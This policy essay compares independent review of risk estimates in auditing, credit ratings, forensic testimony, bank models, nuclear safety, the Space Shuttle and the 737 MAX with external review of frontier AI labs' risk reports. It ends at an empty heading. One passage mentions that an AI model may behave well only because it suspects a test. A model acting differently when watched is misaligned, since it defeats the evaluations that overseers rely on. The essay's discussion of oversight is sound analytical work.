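A 2011 reform in Italy changed how towns got their auditors but kept the national rules that set minimum and maximum fees. Until 2012, mayors in effect chose the professional accountants who oversaw their towns' budgets. Under the reform, a computer draws a new auditor at random from a list when the previous one's three-year term ends. Because terms ended at different times, Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that already had a randomly drawn auditor with towns still waiting for one, in a sample of 5,603 towns.

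Towns with an auditor drawn by lot increased their budget surplus by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent, mainly by collecting more property tax rather than cutting spending. The share of auditors who served a second term fell from 57 percent to 1 percent, and the share who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 percent to under 1 percent.

The prospect of reappointment seems to have been part of the problem. The reform had a larger effect where the outgoing auditor was in a first term, and so could still be reappointed, than where the auditor was in a second term. The reform worked mainly where the new auditor lived at least an hour away, so social ties probably mattered too.

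The study measured whether towns did what the national government wanted, which is a less direct test than checking whether an auditor's report is accurate. But it suggests that ending payment would not by itself make a reviewer independent. METR takes no fee for its assessments of AI labs, yet a lab can still decide whether to invite it back. In 2019, Italy's large cities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees, which shows that those who are audited dislike losing that choice.

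### Changing who pays

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but in the early 1970s the two main American agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Critics later blamed this arrangement for the generous ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, and this gap provides a good test of whether who pays affects ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because the comparison uses Moody's ratings of the same bonds, a general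 improvement in the bonds can't explain the change.

The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up by one category. That lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, which Jiang and colleagues identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

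These were ordinary corporate bonds, three decades before the crisis. For the later period, Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on ratings of collateralized debt obligations, securities built from pools of loans. Within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings, but did not set the initial ones, judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

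### Experts who know which side hired them

Most professional reviewers would never commit fraud by inventing pollution readings, but even sincere experts can lean toward whoever hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score how dangerous several offenders were. All read the same files, but the researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

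Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average expert on the prosecution side gave a higher score than about 80 percent of those on the defense side. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that the bias was stronger on the less standardized of the two instruments. That is a bad sign for AI risk reports, which rely heavily on judgment and have no standard scoring method.

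Later experiments have given mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert had 159 psychologists and psychology students assess an accusation of child sexual abuse. Their ratings of the accuser's credibility did not differ significantly by who had supposedly retained them, but those working for the defense emphasized evidence against the accuser more than those on the other side did. Filling in a grid that compared rival explanations did not remove this slant. A reviewer's verdict can therefore look neutral even when the reviewer's choice of evidence is slanted.

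Experts also choose their clients. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Nine percent would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. The nine percent opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Random assignment only partly solves this problem, because experts still decide whether to join the pool.

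### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much they could lose. In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), two US bank regulators asked for "effective challenge" of these models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the models changed. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.) The challenger needs three things:

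- Incentives. The people who check a model should have no stake in whether it passes, and their pay should reflect the quality of their review.
- Competence. They need the technical skill to find errors and a good knowledge of the business that uses the model.
- Influence. They need authority and support from senior managers. The regulators suggested looking for actual cases in which the bank had changed a model because of a review.

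Gujarat's reform mainly improved incentives. The Pentagon's cost estimators are competent and have protected positions, but they have had little influence over budgets. Banks usually employ their own challengers, so most challenge at banks is not independent.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the earlier version for the banks it supervises. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and now defines it by expertise, independence, and the standing to bring about changes. But the guidance is explicitly unenforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also accepts that a bank may use a model before anyone has validated it if the business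 need is urgent, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly.

There seems to be no study of whether effective challenge made banks' models more accurate. The data for one should exist, because banks routinely compare their models' forecasts of trading losses with the actual losses. The three conditions are a sensible checklist from experienced supervisors, but their effect will remain unmeasured until someone compares the accuracy of forecasts at banks with stronger and weaker challenge.

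### Access and expertise

A company may tell more to a reviewer it has chosen and trusts. The bond market offers some evidence. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch in the 1970s and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. One interpretation is that contracts with issuers gave agencies private information, and that some of the higher ratings were deserved.

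Both findings could be right, because an agency can become better at telling strong companies from weak ones while rating all of them too generously. Jiang and colleagues found increases only for certain bonds, but this does not settle the question either, since private information may be most useful for companies with weaker credit.

However, a reviewer can have access without being chosen by the organization under review. CAPE has a legal right to the Pentagon's records, and consultants contracted by Norway's finance ministry can stop work until an agency supplies what is missing. Even with a right to documents, a reviewer can't make an engineer volunteer private doubts. None of these studies measured candor directly, so the claim that people speak more openly to a reviewer their employer picked is plausible but untested.

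The worry about expertise has better support. In a later abstract of the Italian study, Vannutelli reports that the reform worked better the more expert the auditor was, and suggests there may be a tradeoff between bias and information. Gujarat could assign auditors at random without losing much because they all held the same certificate and took standard measurements. Far fewer people can assess a frontier AI model, and a lottery that ignored their specialties could assign a biologist to review a cybersecurity argument.

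Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when a client's business is complicated and a reviewer needs time to learn it. In Italy, town auditors drawn by lot serve for three years and have almost no chance of a second term in the same town. A similar arrangement would give a lab's reviewer time to learn its systems without having to please the lab to keep the job.

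## Has independent review corrected judgments about rare disasters?

Outside reviewers have found serious errors in estimates of rare disasters before any disaster happened, but they have had much less success in getting organizations to act on what they found. Reviewers can't check an estimated 1 in 20,000 chance of a nuclear meltdown by repeating a measurement, as Gujarat's backchecks did for pollution. Instead, they have found errors by checking the arithmetic, looking for missing causes and counting smaller failures that had already happened.

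### An estimate of reactor risk

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the largest study yet of how likely reactors were to have a serious accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the American Nuclear Society, reports that the AEC's Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published the study that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400.

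No commercial reactor had yet suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, so the analysts had to estimate its probability from the chances that individual parts would fail. They used event trees, which trace how a mishap such as a broken pipe could develop, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. They put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five. The NRC added in its press release that someone living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

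Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven scientists, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the work. Some had criticized the study, some had defended it and others had taken no part in the dispute. They had a year, the published report, testimony from all sides and the cooperation of the NRC's staff, but they could only give advice. They were not fully independent, because one member worked for the electricity industry's research institute and another, Robert Budnitz, became deputy director of the NRC's research office a month before the group finished.

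Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method used in WASH-1400 and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. On television in 1979, Lewis said he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed that it had (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*).

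### Errors that reviewers could find without an accident

One calculation estimated the chance that three neighboring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. Data put the chance for a single rod at 1 in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred comes from a shared cause that disables all three, the chance is 1 in a million. WASH-1400 treated these figures as lower and upper limits and took the square root of their product, which gives 1 in a billion. An ordinary average gives about 1 in 2 million, some 500 times higher. No evidence favored the first method, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

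The group also counted an actual failure. During a test, operators of a US-designed reactor in Germany had found its whole emergency shutdown system out of order. From that one event in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), the group calculated that such a system would fail about six out of every 100,000 times it was needed, which was four to five times WASH-1400's figure.

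The reviewers also looked for causes of accidents that WASH-1400 had missed. In March 1975, seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Yet WASH-1400 did not identify fire as an important cause. The reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed.

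An appendix to WASH-1400 did analyze Browns Ferry, but poorly. The reactor's last four working relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because they ran out of compressed air. The analysts treated that time as random and calculated a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of gas would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

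Some errors exaggerated the risk. WASH-1400 gave operators little credit for improvising, although improvisation saved Browns Ferry, and its method of smoothing probabilities between accident categories raised the total without good reason. Because other errors understated the risk, the group could not say whether the total was too high or too low. It reviewed the study but did not produce its own estimate.

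The group's main complaint about access was that the published study, though almost a foot thick, was nearly impossible to follow. Readers often could not tell whether a number came from data, a model or someone's opinion. The AEC's regulatory staff had already expressed reservations about the method in their *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), and critics sent in more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft. According to Lewis and colleagues, the study team ignored or evaded some of the valid comments.

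### What the regulator withdrew

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It told its staff not to base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, and to check which past decisions had relied on them. Every copy of WASH-1400 sent out from then on would come with the Lewis report.

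The NRC kept the method and encouraged its staff to use it to compare accident sequences. An error that affects every sequence about equally has little effect on their ranking, even if it makes the total badly wrong.

This is about as much as an advisory review can achieve. The reviewers reported before any US commercial reactor had melted, and the regulator publicly disowned its main risk estimate within five months. But Lewis and colleagues had also warned that the NRC was neglecting routine disturbances, small coolant leaks and human error, although WASH-1400 had shown that all three mattered. On February 26, 1979, Hendrie told a House subcommittee that the safety record supported the NRC's approach (*Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1979). On March 28, a routine disturbance at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a small leak through a stuck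 valve. The operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling, and part of the core melted.

The accident does not prove that the review failed, because six months was too short to retrain operators across the country. But it does show that withdrawing a number is easier than acting on the underlying dangers. The NRC revised how it considered severe accidents in environmental reviews only after the accident, as it explained in *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act*.

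The industry's research institute disagreed with Lewis about the total. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that WASH-1400 had probably overestimated the risk, and that if it had underestimated it, the error was less than a factor of four. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, later compared the estimate with experience. They counted three core-melt accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate but just inside the range WASH-1400 gave. However, three reactors melted at Fukushima, and counting each one gives one per 3,000, which is outside the range. The comparison is loose because WASH-1400 covered American reactors and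 Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Four decades of experience suggest that the estimate was too low but don't show by how much.

### A thousandfold disagreement about the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. He read flight reviews, heard testimony and interviewed engineers. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

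Estimates for the main engines alone differed nearly as much.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, for undiscovered faults only | at least 1 in 500 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

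The manufacturer's engineers gave an estimate closer to that of NASA's managers than to that of NASA's engineers, so technical knowledge alone did not produce caution. Feynman based his estimate on test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, though much less often in the second half. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

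Feynman wrote after the disaster, but others had challenged NASA's numbers before it. The shuttle was due to launch a probe carrying plutonium, so NASA had to estimate the chance of a launch accident. The first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set this record aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the Air Force objected that the study had disregarded its own data, "apparently per sponsor direction", and that the record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson center then put the probability of a booster failure, the kind of failure that destroyed Challenger, at 1 in 100,000.

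The Air Force could see the data and spotted the error, but it couldn't make NASA change the figure. Pentagon cost estimators were often in the same position.

### How dangerous was it really?

The working engineers were also too optimistic. In *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (2011), Pearlman relays a newspaper account of a NASA study that used 30 years of experience to recalculate the early risk. The study put the chance of losing the shuttle at about 1 in 10 for each of the flights leading up to Challenger. Benjamin and colleagues use a version that gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. Both figures come from models, but they fit the record tolerably well. At 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of one loss or none in the first 25 flights was about 27 percent.

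*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) found that the risk had barely improved over those 25 flights. It dropped substantially only after Challenger, and again after Columbia broke up in 2003, because the accidents exposed the main dangers.

The shuttle program's manager, John Shannon, was only partly right when he told the newspaper that there had been no way to know the true risk at the time. NASA had the boosters' record and chose not to use it. But few people understood the danger of insulating foam breaking off the fuel tank, which is what destroyed Columbia. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed risk analysis just before Challenger would have put the risk about five times too low, so a reviewer could have raised the managers' risk estimate a thousandfold and still have been too optimistic.

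They suggest adding a margin for unknown dangers, based on how earlier systems turned out. Early rockets in the Soviet Soyuz family failed about ten times as often as their known problems would explain, and early American Atlas rockets failed three times as often. Delta had almost no excess failures because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The margin works like Britain's uplift for transport projects and depends just as much on the choice of past cases.

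### NASA's technical authority

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the boosters and created a safety office that reported directly to NASA's head. A National Research Council panel also checked the agency's risk assessments. The board that investigated Columbia found that these changes had not fixed the problem. The programs still funded the safety staff who were meant to check them, and the shuttle's manager was responsible for cost and schedule as well as safety.

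The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding, that would control the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. It would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This would have let the challengers veto waivers, which is much more power than Lewis or Feynman had.

NASA's arrangement was less separate. It gave engineering, safety and medical staff lines of authority that did not run through program managers, but most of them stayed at the centers that did the work. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, says the safety authority began in 2004. He credits it with a better route for appealing dissenting opinions, a clearer role in risk decisions, and senior posts that gave safety specialists a career. However, he was presenting the work of Johnson Space Center's own safety organization,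 and he relied mainly on interviews and earlier reports.

The shuttle's later record can't show whether the authority worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but even if each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the chance of 22 flights without one was 64 percent.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners in the United States, but it lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. Boeing's employees know more about a Boeing aircraft than most regulators could. The selected employees act for the FAA when they approve a document, but Boeing pays them and makes decisions about their careers.

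Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. It relied on one sensor at a time and automatically pushed the plane's nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognize a malfunction and counteract it. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that some FAA flight-test staff knew of this change, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA also left approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing.

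FAA managers could overrule specialists who did object. In its 2020 investigation, the House transportation committee described a case involving a different hazard, in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against specialists who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables.

In October 2018 a malfunction of MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to a crash off Indonesia that killed 189 people. Within weeks the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA already had its own alarming estimate and the power to ground the fleet, so a lack of information or authority can't explain the delay. It had no rule for what level of estimated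 risk required grounding the aircraft.

In December 2020, Congress began requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The FAA must also approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and the law penalizes managers who interfere with them. The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. But manufacturers' employees still do much of the work, because the FAA does not have the staff to replace them.

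### The cases nobody remembers

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong. When a review fixes a design in time, there is no accident to investigate, so the famous cases are weak evidence of how often outside review works. A fair test would count the misses, false alarms and justified objections in every outside review of disaster estimates in one industry. There seems to be no such study.

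The successor to WASH-1400 was a study of five nuclear plants. The NRC asked for a peer review of the draft because the results would play a large part in its policy on severe accidents (NRC). It then changed the report in response to comments. One review committee, led by Herbert Kouts, who had been in Lewis's group, called it a good report and said that the revised draft had benefited from openness to criticism (NRC). This shows that the NRC learned to invite challenge earlier, but not that the new estimates were right.

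Apollo is an example of a false alarm. Jones reports that a NASA analysis in the 1960s gave the moon program less than a 5 percent chance of success. The agency's head feared that such numbers could do irreparable harm and ended the work. Six of the seven attempted landings then succeeded, which seemed to prove him right. The forecast was far too pessimistic, or it proved wrong because it scared people into being more careful. Either way, NASA came to distrust risk calculations just as it was designing the shuttle, whose critics had more accurate risk estimates.

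### Counting the near misses

If an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 100 times, the accident happens once in a million times. But the first two fail together once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often as the accident. Partial failures like this, called precursors, let a reviewer test part of an estimate long before a disaster.

The shuttle's booster seals show how much such a test could have revealed. Johnson lists gas leaks past the seals or similar trouble on 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster, including each of the last ten. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 could be right only if seal trouble led to disaster at most once in about 58,000 times. Nobody understood the seals well enough to claim that. If seal trouble led to disaster once in 50 times, the risk from the seals alone was about 1 in 86 per flight.

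NASA's managers drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Hot gas had eroded one seal to a third of the depth at which seals failed in a test, and the managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

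Lewis and colleagues asked the NRC to analyze precursors as they appeared, and in 1979 it set up a program to do so. Analysts can enter what happened at a plant into its risk model. If inspectors find that an emergency pump had been broken for months, for instance, analysts can use the model to estimate how much that raised the chance of a meltdown, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains. Anthropic made an informal judgment of this sort when it raised its misalignment rating after its models' cybersecurity incidents.

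It is hard to decide what counts as a near miss. Lewis and colleagues noted that hundreds of cars pass within five feet of one's own every day, but few come close to a collision. The analyst needs to know what kept an event from getting worse and how easily that could have failed. Without this information, different readers can find the same long list of incidents alarming or reassuring.

A reviewer also has to hear about the event. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so the core did not melt. A year later, Lewis and colleagues wrote that, with the possible exception of Browns Ferry, any precursors missing from WASH-1400 that had occurred had "so far escaped recognition". Six months after that, the operators at Three Mile Island made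 the same mistake, having never been told about Davis-Besse.

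## What outside checks do frontier AI labs have now?

As of December 2026, outsiders check the leading labs' risk assessments mostly because the labs invite them. Anthropic has detailed rules for external review, but there is no sign that those rules had required a review by July 2026. A European regulator can demand access to a model. In the United States, California requires companies to publish safety frameworks, a similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 provides for an annual independent audit. Six companies have also promised the White House they will hire an outside auditor by the end of the year.

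### What Anthropic has to report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires a Risk Report to cover every model the public can use, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research are well above those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic must explain how the harm could occur, what its tests found and which safeguards it uses. It then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

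Anthropic must also report where its safeguards departed from those described in its previous report. If it started using a powerful model internally between two reports, it must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable given what has emerged since. Most risk assessments lack this kind of later check on earlier judgments. The requirements are a start, but Anthropic does the checking itself, and the policy doesn't require it to compare old risk ratings with later incidents.

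### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

A review is compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Otherwise, it is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public report also leaves out too much for an outsider to judge that conclusion. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the report leaves out too much, but Anthropic itself decides whether the model crosses the threshold.

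The two conditions do not seem to have applied to any review METR had published by July. Anthropic's public log of policy changes, which runs to May, does not record a model crossing the threshold, and neither does the July policy.

The July version also settled a dispute about the threshold in a way that makes it harder to cross. Suppose AI progress, measured as growth in effective computing power, has been ninefold a year. Human researchers then run short of ideas, and progress would fall to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Without them, ninefold growth would take two years, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. The model still does not cross the July threshold, because progress is no faster than before.

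Anthropic defines the threshold this way because it wants to catch the point at which AI progress starts to speed itself up, and a steady overall pace suggests that this hasn't happened. But the definition also determines when outsiders must see the report, and a lab whose research depends heavily on AI seems worth reviewing even if its progress is steady. Setting a lower threshold for outside review than for the strictest safeguards would avoid this problem, and the policy says that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

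### The trust's power to ask

Since April 29, 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, whether or not a model has crossed any threshold. It also gained the right to approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. This is probably the strongest provision in the policy, because the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can request a review even if its executives haven't reached an unwelcome conclusion themselves.

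The trust relies largely on the company for the information it needs to decide when to request a review. A review may be private, and the policy does not require anyone to announce the request, so outsiders can't infer from the lack of an announcement whether the trust requested a review of the August 2026 report. The board can change the policy, and with it the trust's powers, after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July.

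### What a reviewer sees

For a full external review, Anthropic has to choose people who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. The reviewers should have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The ban on financial interests covers both reviewers and their superiors, and close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff also disqualify a reviewer.

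The reviewers receive the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as each section has an outside reviewer. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they can recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, which matters because nobody else outside the company can see what was removed.

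Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions, but the reviewers have no right to interview staff, inspect the underlying data or run their own tests. The policy therefore guarantees only a review of the argument. Deeper access, such as the embedded access METR now has, requires a separate agreement.

Reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. The policy does not require the company to reply or change its plans. At the Pentagon, by contrast, the deciding official must consider CAPE's estimate before approving a program.

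The review can also come late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. A model released just after one report's cut-off date could be in use for about seven months before the next report covers it, and about eight months before a reviewer comments. If the new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks sooner, but the review rules do not cover that analysis. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and trust see a report, and may later require this.

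### Critics on the payroll and audits of procedure

Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team has the job of challenging the company's safety claims. It reviewed the 2025 practice report, and Anthropic published the team's criticism alongside METR's. Under the current policy, staff comments on each Risk Report go to the trust as well as the board, so a critic's objection should reach people the executives don't control. But the policy doesn't name the stress-testing team or require a separate written review from it.

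About once a year Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its own main procedures. The review takes place whatever the company concludes about its models, but by design it doesn't assess whether those conclusions are right. Anthropic passes if the experts drafted a report, the staff commented on it and the executives signed it, even if the report's risk rating is far too low.

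### The other labs

The other four companies' frameworks give outsiders a smaller guaranteed role. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own staff receives evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. A board committee can delay a release. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. The advisory group may also ask an outside expert for an opinion on the evidence.

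Before Google DeepMind publicly releases a model that reaches a critical capability, its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) requires an internal governance body to approve a safety case, which is a written argument that the risk is acceptable. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) uses outside experts mainly to help identify how a model could cause a catastrophe. xAI, now part of SpaceX, keeps most of the discretion over outside access under its Risk Management Framework (August 2025).

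| Company | Who decides | When outsiders take part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust too in some cases | When both conditions for compulsory review hold, when the trust asks, or by invitation |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | When OpenAI thinks testing is warranted and testers are available |
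| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | When the company thinks it would help |
| Meta | Senior leaders | Mainly when identifying threats |
| xAI | The company's managers | At the company's discretion |

A framework's wording is only a rough guide to what a lab does. Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, though no clause required them to. An internal group can help only if someone listens to it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. Months later, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was hacked, and OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack.

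### Europe's external evaluators

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over these models. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

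Under the code, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test its model in addition to its own testing. The company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. It can also go ahead without outside testing if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

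The second exception may be important because so few people can do this work. The company also chooses the evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the reform. And the evaluators only test the model, while the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For instance, a test may show that a model can help with most steps of making a pathogen, but not how likely someone is to get past the safeguards and use it that way.

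The developer must send its risk assessment to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge it directly. The office may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, this gives an outsider a right of access that most other arrangements lack. Its value will depend on how often the office uses it and whether the office can hire people able to challenge a lab's experts.

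### American state laws and a stalled federal bill

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to disclose how they assess risks but does not require outside review. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, even if they used none.

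Developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This gives an outside body regular information about models the public can't yet use, though the company writes the summary. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, about 18 hours of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

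SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish under it, which could make a voluntary promise of outside review binding. But Anthropic handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking the review clause in its voluntary policy would not necessarily break California law.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Prompt reports could help an outside assessor, who can use near misses to test a lab's claim that a disaster is unlikely. But the law relies more on disclosure than on outside review.

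Illinois' SB 315 is stricter because it provides for an annual independent audit. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor examines. Checking that a company followed its own framework is much easier than checking that its risk judgments are sound, and a company with undemanding rules can easily pass an audit that only checks whether it followed them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks or protect companies more than the public.

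In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation." The president opposed federal legislation, and at the end of September Duball described Congress as at an impasse. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that rapid technical change had made an earlier House task force's AI proposals obsolete. The companies and the White House agreed on voluntary commitments instead.

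The government has a separate process for vetting models before release, but that is voluntary too, and Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for it. Only the companies that may take part would know the details, so outsiders would be unable to judge how demanding the vetting is.

### The White House commitments

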